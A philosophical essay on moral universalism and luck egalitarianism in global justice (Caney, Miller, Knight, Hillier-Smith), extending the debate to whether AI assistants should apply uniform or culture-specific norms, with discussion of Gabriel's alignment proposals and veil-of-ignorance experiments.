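Nussbaum's fourth argument depends on foreigners being like fellow citizens in the respects that matter. In Chapter 2 of *Justice Beyond Borders*, Caney turned this thought into a general argument for moral universalism, the view that some moral values apply to all persons:

1. There are some valid moral principles.
2. The principles that apply to some persons apply to everyone who is like them in morally relevant ways.
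3. Persons throughout the world are alike in some morally relevant ways.
4. Therefore some moral principles apply to all persons.

Only a complete moral sceptic would reject the first premise, and Caney considers the second a truism. He expects most of the disagreement to be about the third. He supports it by noting that people everywhere feel pain, fall ill and need food and water. He also cites Nussbaum's list of human goods, which includes friendship, play and the ability to choose how to live. Rorty and others deny that there is a common human nature, but Caney replies that his premise requires only that people have a few important things in common, not that they be identical or even very similar.

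To extend a principle to everyone, we have to find the feature that makes it valid for some people and then show that the others have that feature too. Having some other feature in common is not enough. The fact that everyone feels pain supports a principle against torture, but not one about who should choose a husband. Caney accepts this. He says that his argument gives only the logical structure for a defence of universal values, and that each value needs its own further argument.

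Caney also claims that only some values are universal, and he notes that most people take a relativist view of etiquette. A universal principle can require different actions in different places. Arriving an hour late for dinner may be normal in one city and insulting in another, so the same principle of consideration for one's host can require different arrival times. Caney takes the general point from T. M. Scanlon, who calls it parametric universalism. The local expectation matters because it affects the host's feelings and plans, but it is not right merely because most people share it.

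A principle can apply to everyone even if not everyone accepts it. If a woman has a right to refuse a marriage, she has it even in a country where most people think she doesn't. Caney's argument concerns universalism of scope, on which a value applies to all persons. He distinguishes this from universalism of justification, on which the value can be justified to all persons in terms they would accept.

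The main opposing view is cultural relativism, on which the correct moral principles for a person are those her community commonly holds. An assistant follows a rule of this kind if it tells a woman to obey her parents because most people in her country think she should. Caney rejects some familiar refutations of relativism, such as the claim that it contradicts itself. A relativist can say that all moral judgements are relative but that her theory about them is not a moral judgement. He does think relativists face a serious difficulty in deciding which culture counts. A woman may belong to a nation, a religion, a class, a profession and a region, whose principles may conflict. Relativists have to explain why one of these groups has authority over her, and nationality is not an obvious choice.

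### The scope argument for civil and political rights

In Chapter 3, Caney applies this structure to rights such as freedom of belief, freedom of association and a fair trial. His argument has the same form as his case for global equality of opportunity. He begins from the reasons that people in liberal democracies usually give for their own rights:

1. The usual justifications of civil and political rights appeal to something about persons as such, and not to their citizenship.
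2. People in other countries are persons in the same sense.
3. Therefore, if these justifications succeed, people in other countries have the same rights.

Caney accepts that some rights depend on membership, such as the right to vote in a particular country's elections. But he thinks the standard arguments for other rights, of which he examines four kinds, apply to foreigners as much as to citizens.

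Brian Barry holds that principles of justice are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them. He argues that because people disagree about how to live, they could reasonably reject a state that imposed one way of life on everybody, so they should have freedom of belief and association. The argument isn't specific to any country, but it assumes that people in every society disagree about how to live. Barry says explicitly that they do, even in societies that look united from the outside.

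Jürgen Habermas argues that a claim about justice is correct only if it could be justified to free and equal persons in an open discussion. He bases this on what people do when they make moral claims, and people make them in every language.

The third kind of justification is the closest to Kant. Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm argue that persons have a moral status that forbids others to use them for social goals. This status cannot stop at a border, but Caney thinks the status alone cannot establish a list of rights. Respect for persons seems to require freedom of choice, for example, but it does not determine which choices to protect. In Nagel's version, people also have a duty not to violate rights but no duty to prevent others from violating them. Caney uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why this is hard to accept. A racist gang is about to beat up a man called Ali,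 and someone who wants to stop the attack can find out where he is going only by breaking into another man's office. Nagel's principle seems to forbid the break-in, even though this minor wrong would prevent a serious one.

Caney prefers a fourth justification, which combines equal status with an account of what is good for people. He argues that people have an interest in living well, and that civil and political rights protect that interest by keeping people physically safe and letting them run their own lives. Following John Stuart Mill, he adds that individuals are often the best judges of their own interests and usually care about them more than anyone else does.

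This version is more specific about which rights people have, but its assumptions are easier to dispute. Critics often describe running one's own life as a Western value. Caney answers that Buddhists emphasise each person's own search for perfection, and that the Ghanaian philosophers Kwame Gyekye and Kwasi Wiredu find a high regard for independence in Akan thought. He acknowledges that some Buddhists deny that persons are inviolable. These examples refute the claim that only Westerners value independence, but they do not show how much people elsewhere value it.

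All four justifications assume what Caney calls a universalist conception of moral personality, which holds that people matter morally because they are persons, regardless of nationality, race or class. Someone who bases her rights on her country's constitution, or on a history of struggle that its citizens share, can therefore reject his first premise. But she can then no longer say that a foreign government wrongs its own people when it jails them for their beliefs, unless doing so breaks its own traditions.

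If the second of the two women with arranged marriages may refuse because she is the best judge of whom she can live with, then the first may refuse too, unless she is a worse judge. An opponent of the fourth justification would have to prove that she is. Most people in her country believe in obedience to parents, but that does not show that she is a worse judge. It may mean that refusing would have worse consequences for her, and an honest adviser would warn her about them.

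## If nobody chooses a nationality, does it follow that nationality is irrelevant?

The British political philosopher David Miller argued in 2005 that the cosmopolitan argument from luck depends on calling nationality morally "arbitrary" in one sense in the premise and in another sense in the conclusion.

### Unchosen and irrelevant

The argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the premise, a feature is arbitrary if the person who has it is not responsible for having it, which is usually true of nationality. In the conclusion, a feature is arbitrary if it gives us no reason to treat the person differently, as hair colour gives a hospital no reason to see one patient before another. How someone came to have a feature is a separate question from what other people may do because of it.

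To get from the premise to the conclusion, cosmopolitans need a principle that links the two senses. Miller suggests an obvious candidate, which would make the argument valid:

1. People are not responsible for the nationality they were born with.
2. If two people differ only in features for which they are not responsible, it is wrong to treat them differently.
3. Therefore it is wrong to treat people differently merely because they were born with different nationalities.

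Miller rejects the second step, using disability from birth as a counterexample. A girl born unable to walk did not choose her disability any more than her hair colour, but nearly everyone thinks she should get extra help, such as a wheelchair. Nationality might be like hair colour or like disability. We cannot tell which from the fact that nobody chose it, since nobody chose their hair colour or a disability from birth either.

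In *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011), the philosopher Nils Holtug objected to Miller that luck egalitarians have no difficulty with the disabled girl, because they want to compensate people for bad luck. Miller agreed and offered a different example in his reply, which an online reprint confusingly titles *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*. Eye colour is irrelevant to most jobs, but if a film script describes a character as blue-eyed, it is relevant to who gets the part, even though the actors did not choose their eye colour. We therefore need to know which features matter to a decision before we can call any feature irrelevant to it. Miller concludes that calling nationality arbitrary "has no independent justificatory force".

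The director can easily explain why she wants an actor with blue eyes for the film role. People who favour their compatriots have to give a comparable explanation, because the film example does not show that nationality is relevant to anything.

Caney could avoid the ambiguity by relying on his comparison between nationality and class. Miller replies that equality among citizens may depend on a relationship that only citizens share. They identify with one another, make most of their important political decisions together, and support each other through illness, disability and unemployment. If this is why class should not limit a child's opportunities, then a poor child has a claim on her richer compatriots that a foreign child lacks, even though neither child chose her parents. Miller accepts that trade, pollution and international institutions are making relationships across borders more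 like those within them, and that this should change our idea of global justice, but he denies that it has already made national membership irrelevant.

### Worse off instead of treated differently

Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, accepts that the linking principle is implausible but thinks cosmopolitans can do without it. He replaces "treated differently" with "worse off". On his version, it is wrong for two people to have unequal levels of advantage if they differ only in features they are not responsible for. This gives "arbitrary" a third sense, in which a feature is arbitrary if it does not justify disadvantage.

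The girl who cannot walk is no longer a counterexample. Giving her a wheelchair treats her differently from other children but brings her life closer to theirs. If her school gave every child the same equipment, she would be worse off because of something she is not responsible for, so the revised principle requires the school to treat her differently. Likewise, people in a country with a famine should get more food aid than people in a well-fed country because they are hungry. Their nationality makes no difference in itself.

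The revised principle also allows a director to cast a blue-eyed actor in the film role that calls for blue eyes, and a brown-eyed actor can lose the part without having grounds to complain about the casting. But if such opportunities give blue-eyed people better lives, a luck egalitarian will want to correct the result, perhaps through taxation.

Knight states his full argument in three premises and a conclusion:

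1. We owe all persons equal consideration.
2. Equal consideration implies that we must not disadvantage people on the basis of their race or sex.
3. Disadvantaging people on these grounds denies them equal consideration because they are not responsible for their race or sex. This fact is both necessary and sufficient for the denial.
4. Therefore nobody should suffer a disadvantage on the basis of things for which they are not responsible.

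Knight uses "responsibility" to mean only that something results from a person's own agency. A man who works overtime purely for the money may deserve no moral praise, but he is still responsible for the extra work.

According to Knight, Miller accepts the first two premises, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third. If lack of responsibility is enough by itself to make racial disadvantage wrong, it should be enough in other cases. Most people, with exceptions such as those who have freely changed their citizenship, are not responsible for their nationality, so it should not leave them worse off.

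The conclusion also applies to inequalities from inborn talent, which Caney's principle of equal opportunity permits. A cosmopolitan who objects to the effects of nationality but not to those of talent cannot use Knight's argument unchanged.

### Does it matter that people can choose a religion?

Religion is a good test of Knight's third premise because people sometimes choose it. Suppose a woman who grew up without religion studies several faiths and converts to Islam at thirty. She is as responsible for her religion as most people are for their careers. Yet a landlord who turns her away because she is Muslim denies her equal consideration. Something other than lack of choice must make this wrong, and it might also be what makes racism and sexism wrong.

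We can test race in a similar way by imagining a safe, free pill that changes skin colour. Black people who declined the pill would be responsible for remaining black, but racism against them would be just as wrong as it is now.

Knight admits that people can become responsible for a religious belief by seeking out holy texts or going to meetings, and that such a belief still seems an inappropriate basis for inequality. He argues that a belief should affect someone's share only through what it leads her to do. If a convert decides to work fewer hours because of her faith, she is responsible for the hours and so for the lower income. If her faith doesn't change how hard she works or what risks she takes, it gives no reason for her to have less.

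This is the right result, but Knight's explanation is incomplete. Suppose the woman knew before she converted that many local landlords refuse Muslims. Her worse housing is then a predictable result of her choice, just as lower pay is a predictable result of working fewer hours. To hold her responsible for lower pay but not for worse housing, Knight has to say that she should not be worse off because of other people's prejudice. That is a judgement about which reasons landlords may act on, so he needs an account of which features are relevant, as Miller said cosmopolitans do.

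Knight could give up the claim that lack of responsibility is necessary for the wrong. His conclusion requires only that it is sufficient, and the convert is not a counterexample to that. But his evidence for this was that lack of responsibility explains why racism and sexism are wrong. If prejudice or contempt explains this better, we need a different reason to think that an unchosen disadvantage is always unjust.

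### Special duties to compatriots

Miller also attacks the third premise more directly. If Swedes have special duties to one another, they may end up better off than foreigners even though nobody has denied foreigners equal consideration.

Miller's main example is a missing child. Every child's disappearance is equally bad, and the police should search equally hard for each one. But a father should devote all his time to finding his own daughter, and people from her village have more reason to join the search than people from elsewhere. A stranger in another town still has to tell the police anything he knows. Miller uses this example to separate the claim that every child matters equally from claims about what each of us must do. He argues that moral cosmopolitanism implies that we owe something to everyone, but not that we owe everyone equal shares.

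Knight replies with an argument like the one Nussbaum gave in 1994. The father's duty may come from a general duty to protect children, since parents search harder and more willingly than strangers would. Knight takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who regards special duties as general duties divided among particular people. A lifeguard, for instance, has a special duty to rescue swimmers because somebody has to do it and she has the training.

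Miller had already argued in *On Nationality* that this explanation does not work for nations. Swedes then had an average income of about $24,000 a year and Somalis about $120. If we were dividing up a general duty to help the poor, it would be absurd to make Swedes responsible for poor Swedes and Somalis responsible for poor Somalis. Miller concluded that anyone who values duties to compatriots has to regard them as basic. Knight agrees that this division would be inefficient, but concludes instead that Swedes have no duty to put poor Swedes ahead of poorer Somalis. Swedes may still have lesser duties to each other that do not compete with helping Somalis, such as serving on Swedish juries.

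Knight then accuses Miller of assuming that basic duties to compatriots exist, which is what cosmopolitans deny. The accusation is fair, but it doesn't prove that there are no such duties, and Knight concedes that Miller can still oppose cosmopolitanism with a rival set of basic values. Knight's third premise conflicts with the view that we owe more to our compatriots, so someone who is sure of either has a reason to doubt the other.

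Holtug tried to settle whether nationality is irrelevant with a case on which most people would agree. As Miller reports it, two children need rescuing and you can help only one. Holtug thinks it would be obscene to ask their nationalities before deciding, and just as indecent to let nationality decide if you already know it. Learning that one child was in worse health and needed help more urgently would be quite different.

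Miller points out that Holtug would presumably let you save your own child first, so Holtug must object to nationality in particular. He suspects that Holtug thinks of a nation as a collection of shared habits. If Swedes shared only a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, it would be bizarre to rescue someone first because he liked them too. But according to Miller, national identity means being committed to a group of people and expecting them to be committed to you in return. When you pull a fellow Swede out of the water first, you recognise him as someone who would be expected to do the same for you.

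Holtug also objects that we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots. Miller accepts that schools and other institutions have to teach people to think of themselves as, for example, French, but he does not think this makes the bond an illusion. He thinks maintaining a shared identity is justified because it helps strangers support democracy and social justice together, provided that all sections of the community can debate and revise what it means.

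This explains well why taxpayers may support a national health service whose patients they will never meet. It fits the drowning children less well, because a small child has not yet committed herself to anyone and may be too young to know what a nation is. Reciprocity also cannot be enough by itself, since white people could agree to rescue each other first and keep their promises. Knight reports Miller's answer, which is that a relationship creates special duties only if it is valuable in itself, if those duties are part of it, and if it is not founded on injustice. A pact among white people fails at least the last condition. But a cosmopolitan may think that a nation also fails it when it keeps the benefits of membership for people born into it, so the dispute about fairness to outsiders returns.

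### Equality as the default

Perhaps cosmopolitans could treat equality as the starting point and ask the defenders of inequality to justify it, without having to prove that nationality is irrelevant. Suppose you have ten tins of food to divide between two strangers you know nothing about. You should give them five each. If you then learn that one of them has not eaten for three days, you have a reason to change the shares.

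*The Egalitarian Case for Open Borders* (Hillier-Smith, 2025) quotes Isaiah Berlin's statement of the view that equality is the default: "equality needs no reasons, only inequality does so". This default lets cosmopolitans rely on a more modest claim about luck, which *On the Usefulness of Luck Egalitarian Arguments for Global Justice* (Schemmel, 2007) describes: arbitrary factors cannot be moral reasons for leaving inequalities unchecked. Taken alone, this claim does not condemn inequality. The result of a coin toss is no reason for the winner to be richer than the loser, but it is also no reason to take the winnings away. Combined with a default of equality, however, the claim means that we must either justify global inequality in some other way or try to reduce it.

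Miller acknowledges that a default of equality puts the burden of proof on people like him. He offers national self-determination as a reason to depart from equality, since nations that govern themselves will make different choices and some will become richer than others. Other reasons come from philosophers who favour equality within states but not between them. *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* (2009) examines seven supposed differences between the two cases and finds that they do not conclusively refute global equality, either separately or together. If equality is the default, this result is significant because global egalitarians do not first have to prove their principle.

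But the default is most convincing when somebody is handing things out and knows nothing about the recipients. The world's incomes differ from the ten tins because billions of people produce them, under rules that governments partly control, and we know a good deal about who made what and who has promised what to whom. Miller also doubts that we can measure whether opportunities are equal between cultures that value different things. The default is easier to defend for shared institutions, because people impose those on each other. Brock (2012) describes this version in *The Decent Life, Equality, Global Justice and the Role of the State*, on which any common order should start from equality and people should justify any departure to those it harms.

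Even then, we need to know what counts as a sufficient reason. The default determines only who has to give a reason first. A patriot who says "because they are my compatriots" has given one, and a cosmopolitan who rejects it has to explain why it is a bad one.

### Hierarchy as the wrong

Relational egalitarians hold that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, not about luck. They locate injustice in relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or look down on others. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case for this view in a 1999 article, "What Is the Point of Equality?" Hillier-Smith quotes her list of ideologies that rank human beings by worth, which includes nationalism alongside racism, sexism and caste.

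Anderson objects to domination even when its victims chose it. Someone who freely signs a contract to become another person's servant, with no right to leave, is still in an unjust relationship. A luck egalitarian may find this hard to explain, because the servant is responsible for signing. The relational view also easily explains the case of the convert and the landlord. The landlord treats Muslims as inferior to other tenants, and it makes no difference whether the convert chose her religion.

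Brock accepts Anderson's criticism of luck egalitarianism, though she grants that the luck argument starts from a powerful intuition. She points out that real egalitarian movements have fought oppression rather than tried to equalise luck. She wants everyone to have the prospect of a decent life, which she thinks often requires equality as well as enough resources. A society that gives girls an adequate education but boys a much better one still wrongs the girls, because the difference makes it easier for men to dominate them. Equal housing may matter less. Brock applies the same test between countries. When rich hospitals recruit every health worker from a poor community, its members suffer an inequality of power that a comparison of personal incomes would miss. She therefore recommends better international regulation, for instance of taxation, as well as transfers of money.

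Fewer inequalities are unjust on the relational view than on luck egalitarianism. For example, inequality between two islands that have never had any contact is not unjust on the relational view, because neither island can dominate the other. The philosopher Christopher Wellman uses a similar point to defend immigration controls. He argues that the relationship between citizens of rich and poor countries is too limited to make inequality between them an urgent problem of justice, and that rich countries can send aid to meet any duty to share their wealth.

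Daniel Sharp replied in 2022 that border controls are themselves a relationship of unequal power. Citizens of a rich state can keep poor migrants away from jobs, safety and education, while the migrants cannot do anything comparable to them. Sharp considers such power objectionable if the excluded people have a significant interest in what they are missing, if the refusal determines whether they can get it without unreasonable difficulty, and if they have no equivalent power in return.

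Hillier-Smith supports Sharp's conclusion but thinks his conditions are too broad. Jeff Bezos can refuse to marry a poor woman whose life the marriage would transform, and Oxford can reject a student for a unique course on which her career depends. Both refusals appear to meet Sharp's conditions, yet neither seems unjust. Hillier-Smith argues that the conditions leave out moral arbitrariness. Everyone has the right to decide whom to marry, and a university has to select students to do its work, but citizens of rich countries have power over migrants mostly because of where they were born.

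Hillier-Smith supports this with two cases from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. In one society, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and other drivers have to make way when the doctors switch on a flashing light. In another, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. Only the lords' privileges are objectionable, because the doctors need theirs to save lives while the lords inherited theirs. He concludes that unequal power is unjust if it comes from a morally arbitrary source or involves oppression, unless something outweighs the injustice. The lords' rank would therefore be unjust even if they treated everyone kindly.

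Hillier-Smith is careful about the ambiguity that Miller identified, and says that a factor must be morally irrelevant, not just unchosen, to count as arbitrary. But the defenders of border controls he considers can claim that citizenship is relevant, since citizens have paid taxes, built institutions together and formed ties to their country. He answers that they could do these things only because they were born there, just as noblemen could contribute to the upkeep of their castles only because they were born noble. He thinks the arbitrary source undermines the claims that come from it.

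This answer again assumes that a reason loses its force if it comes from something unchosen. A daughter can expect her parents to look after her only because she was born to them, and her claim is no weaker because she did nothing to earn it. The nobles' claims also rest partly on birth, so birth alone cannot explain why we reject theirs and accept hers. Hillier-Smith has a stronger argument, which is that exclusion harms migrants and they have no say over it. A country needs a much stronger justification for turning away someone fleeing torture than for refusing a banker who wants better weather, even though neither chose where to be born.

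## Does the argument reach from fair shares to how an AI assistant should answer?

Luck egalitarians compare how much people have. But an assistant's answer is not obviously a share of anything, and two people can get different advice without either having less than the other. Anyone who applies the argument to AI therefore has to explain how an answer can leave a user worse off, or argue from something other than fair shares.

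### The argument in eight steps

The first four steps use Knight's version of the luck argument, which is directed against unequal advantage rather than different treatment. Steps 5 and 7 are the extra premises required for the two stronger conclusions.

1. With few exceptions, people are not responsible for the nation or culture they belong to.
2. Nobody should be worse off than someone else because of something they are not responsible for.
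3. Other things being equal, someone who gets a worse assistant is worse off.
4. Therefore no user should get a worse assistant because of nationality or culture (the equal-service claim).
5. People can demand some protections simply because they are persons, and an assistant can fail to provide them.
6. Therefore an assistant should give every user those protections, whatever the norms of the user's group (the common-floor claim).
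7. It is wrong in itself to treat people differently because of something they are not responsible for.
8. Therefore an assistant should apply the same norms to every user (the uniformity claim).

Step 3 is easy to accept for practical advice, since a tenant who gets the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction may lose her home. But the words "other things being equal" matter, because Knight is concerned with a person's overall level of advantage. Suppose a company can afford to improve its medical answers in only one language and chooses the language of a poor country with few doctors. Users in a rich country now have the worse assistant because of where they live, but a luck egalitarian should approve, because the gap between the two groups' lives has narrowed. The argument therefore supports equal service as a default, with exceptions in favour of people who are worse off in other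 ways.

Step 2 also has to apply to the companies that build assistants. Rawls warned that his principles might not suit private associations. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, proposed a solution in a 2022 article. He argued that a society's basic structure consists partly of technical systems, that AI increasingly shapes these systems, and that egalitarian norms of justice therefore apply to AI used in them.

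Gabriel's argument is convincing for software that screens benefit claims, but less so for a chatbot that someone consults about her wedding. The number of users helps his case. *Positive Alignment* cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and it describes systems that give information and advice as "epistemic and normative infrastructures". But Gabriel's argument is about the members of one society. To extend it to users in different countries, a cosmopolitan also needs Beitz's and Pogge's reasons for applying principles of justice across borders, or Caney's view that these principles apply even without shared institutions.

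The common-floor claim needs step 5 because equal service can be equally bad. An assistant that told neither of the two women about the shelter would serve them equally. To object, we need a standard that does not depend on comparing the two women's treatment. Kant's rule against using people merely as a means is one such standard, and a right that Caney's scope argument extends to both women is another. Neither depends on nationality being a matter of luck, since people who chose their nationality could still demand that an assistant not deceive them.

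The uniformity claim depends on step 7, the linking principle that Knight gave up in his answer to Miller. A cosmopolitan therefore cannot rely on Knight to argue for equal service and then use the abandoned principle to argue for uniformity. He could try to show that every group-specific norm leaves somebody worse off or ranks some users below others, but he would have to show this for each norm separately.

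### Comparing the two women's answers

Local law and services are the easiest case. Giving both women the same answer, based on the second woman's country, would leave the first worse off, because she might call a helpline that cannot help her or rely on a right she does not have.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give a similar example. A user asks whether a contract is enforceable but does not mention a country, so the model has to assume one. Tests of legal AI concentrate on English-language models and include many tasks written for American law. A model that silently assumes American law for everyone treats all users alike, but its answers are useful mainly to Americans. Kazeev and Phan would prefer the model to use clues such as the user's location or, best of all, to ask the user.

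An assistant can also serve some people badly while following one rule for everybody. Suppose its rule is to state the law where the user lives, but its training data contained thousands of documents on one country's law and only a handful on another's. People in the second country will get more wrong answers. This violates the equal-service claim even though the assistant has no group-specific norm.

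Tone rarely leaves anyone worse off. Most people can put up with a pronoun that is slightly too formal, and either woman can ask the assistant to change its style. Tone would matter if the polite version were so indirect that the first woman finished reading without realising that she may refuse, while the second understood this at once. The two women would then have received different information.

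The moral verdict is harder to judge. Suppose the assistant tells the first woman that a daughter ought to accept her parents' choice. If she dreads the marriage and gives in because of this advice, she is worse off. If she shares her parents' beliefs and only wanted reassurance, the advice may suit her better than a lecture on independence. The assistant does not know which is true, so it cannot know whether its verdict harms her.

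We could compare how carefully the assistant reached the two verdicts. If it considered the second woman's own interests but only looked up what the first woman's compatriots think, the first woman got worse service. If it looked up majority opinion for both women and the two majorities happened to disagree, it was equally careless with both, so the first woman cannot complain that the second got better reasoning. She can still object, on Kantian grounds, that her compatriots' opinion has no authority over whom she marries. The second woman can make the same objection, even if she likes her verdict.

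If the assistant withholds information, the first woman is clearly worse off, because she knows of fewer options and could have ignored the shelter's address if she did not want it. There may be good reasons for caution, for example if her parents read her messages and a visible address could put her in danger. But the second woman would need the same caution if her parents read hers, so the reason for caution is the risk, not the culture.

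### Who decides which answer is worse?

Comparing answers is harder when cultures rank goods differently. Miller used two isolated villages to raise this problem against global equality of opportunity. One has a football pitch but no tennis court, and the other has the reverse. Most people would say the villagers have equal opportunities, since both places have somewhere to play sport. Now suppose the first village also has a school but no church, and the second has a church but no school. Someone could declare the villages equal in "access to enlightenment", but Miller calls this sophistry. People who care most about education think the second village is worse off, people who care most about religion think the first is, and neither group thinks one building makes up for the lack of the other.

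Miller's explanation is that people who share a culture already agree on which goods can replace each other. Within one country, people count a school that teaches Russian as equal to one that teaches Italian, but they don't accept good schools as compensation for bad hospitals. People in different countries may not share such an agreement. If Iceland has better education and Portugal has better beaches and swimming pools, we may not be able to say which country does better overall. More data would not help, because the disagreement is about what equality means.

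A difference in tone is like the difference between the football pitch and the tennis court, but the two verdicts on marriage differ more as the school and the church do. Someone who values family loyalty may think the first woman got the better advice, while someone who values independence will prefer the second woman's. A developer who chooses between the verdicts has to rank these values, and critics of Western defaults will ask why the first woman should have to live with the developer's ranking.

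Miller accepts that we can judge extreme cases. A typical citizen of Niger may have a strictly smaller set of opportunities than a typical citizen of France, because she does worse on every basic measure, such as life expectancy and literacy. Similarly, if two answers are identical except that one leaves out the shelter, we can judge that one worse without ranking loyalty against independence, because it contains nothing extra to make up for the omission.

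But Miller adds that in extreme cases we may be objecting to deprivation rather than inequality. To test this, we can imagine that the assistant hides the shelter from both women. The inequality is gone, but now neither woman knows where to go, and most people would think this worse than before. So the common-floor claim better explains what is wrong in the clearest violation of the equal-service claim.

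The user's own standards might determine which answer is better. Kazeev and Phan say that we should judge a recommendation by its results, and that the user's goal determines which results count. If the first woman wants to refuse without losing her parents, the better answer is the one more likely to help her do that, and we don't have to decide whether her culture is right about families. However, she has not told the assistant what she wants, and if nobody has ever told her that daughters can refuse, she may not think of refusing as a possible goal. We could instead ask which answer each woman would want after reading both. If each prefers her own, neither has received a worse answer by her own standards. But an assistant can only guess what they would prefer unless it shows them both answers.

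### Gabriel's three proposals

Before chatbots became widely popular, Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and the developers would be imposing it on them. He asked instead which principles people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

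Gabriel first considered a group-specific answer, in which AI follows the principles of justice that the society around it accepts. Critics of American parole software, for example, judged it by ideas of fairness in the American criminal justice system. He gave three reasons why this could not be the whole answer. Some societies widely support practices that are oppressive or harmful to life. Decent societies may come into conflict because their moral outlooks differ. Advanced AI may also be hard to divide into national versions, just as the internet's common protocols survived governments' attempts to control it locally.

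None of these reasons is about the accident of birth. The first comes closest to the Kantian case for a common floor. The third is a prediction about technology. It looks weaker now than in 2020, because Czolgowski and Iyasele needed only minutes to train a model on a population's answers, though the results were uneven.

Gabriel then made three proposals for finding more global principles. One was to align AI with human rights. People may agree on a right for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel noted that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all produced justifications for human rights. He also pointed out that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an assistant little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also deal mainly with how states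 treat individuals, so somebody has to work out how they apply to a machine.

Gabriel also looked for agreement in existing AI ethics codes. A 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents had found that they converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents interpreted these words differently, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concluded that talk of a worldwide consensus might be premature.

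His second proposal was to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, if they did not know their place in society or their moral beliefs. He thought they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested that they would want humans to keep some control and might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people most.

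Suppose one of the two women is behind this veil and has to choose a rule for the assistant without knowing her country or what she believes about marriage. She would presumably want the assistant to mention the shelter, because she might need it. She would have less reason to insist on the same moral verdict everywhere, because she might share her community's beliefs and could accept local defaults as long as she could reject them. A veil that hides culture therefore gives good support to a common floor but does not directly justify uniform answers.

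The third proposal was social choice, which means combining individual opinions into a collective decision. The difficulty is that even sensible individual rankings can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three people vote on whether an assistant should follow local custom, leave every decision to the user, or ask about the user's beliefs first:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
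|---|---|---|---|
| A | Custom | User decides | Ask first |
| B | User decides | Ask first | Custom |
| C | Ask first | Custom | User decides |

Two of the three prefer custom over letting the user decide, two prefer letting the user decide over asking first, and two prefer asking first over custom. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. Gabriel cites Kenneth Arrow's work and later impossibility theorems, which show that any method of combining rankings consistently must violate at least one condition that seems mild.

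He still valued voting and public discussion because they can make principles legitimate as well as reasonable. But he left open who should vote, and whether individuals or states should be represented. This matters for group-specific norms because if each state casts one vote, the women in a country who want to refuse arranged marriages may have nobody to represent them.

### The veil-of-ignorance experiments

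Gabriel and his colleagues later tested a version of his second proposal in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023). They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analyzed data from 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, which an AI assistant might help. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The researchers assigned positions at random, from a severely disadvantaged one with a low expected harvest to one with a very high expected harvest.

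Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping players who already had good positions. It is easy to predict that people who know they are at the top will choose the second principle, since they gain from it. The researchers wanted to know what people would choose before they learned their position.

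| Study | Participants recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

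An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If 50 percent of people chose this without a veil, about 72 percent would choose it behind one. The estimate from study 1 is very imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The result of study 5 suggests that describing one principle as assistance for the disadvantaged may help, although such a small study could also have missed a modest effect.

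The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked them to choose again with full knowledge. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain from switching, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of the others. Choices to maximise the harvest were less stable, and the veil did not make them more stable. Among people who had made that choice and now stood to lose, 29 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 33 percent of the others.

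Fairness also seems to explain the choices behind the veil better than caution does. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness unprompted accounted for 51.2 percent of the variation in their choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people may mention fairness to justify a choice they made for another reason.

These results support the luck egalitarian's starting point, that people who do not know who will be lucky tend to favour the unlucky. They are much weaker evidence about culture, because participants did not know their position in the harvesting task but did know their nationality, their religion and what they believed about families. Everyone in the game also wanted trees, so participants did not need to agree on what counts as a good life. Miller's measuring problem did not arise, because it depends on people disagreeing about what to count.

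In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, Weidinger and Gabriel described the studies as a proof of concept for gathering people's considered views. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers wanted to see whether the results would hold for other uses of AI and across many regions and cultures. A study closer to the marriage example would ask participants to choose a rule for advising someone before they learned that person's country and beliefs. Participants would still know their own beliefs, so the study would be weaker than the veil Gabriel described.

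### Two proposals for a shared floor

More recent proposals for a shared minimum standard specify what every assistant should do, without waiting for a vote or a worldwide consensus. Kazeev and Phan reject the idea that AI should reflect people's existing preferences, whether those of all humanity or of each group, because raters tend to reward answers that agree with them and many popular values help keep bad institutions in place. They propose that an assistant should give the answer that best solves the user's problem among those that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. If no answer meets all three conditions, it should decline.

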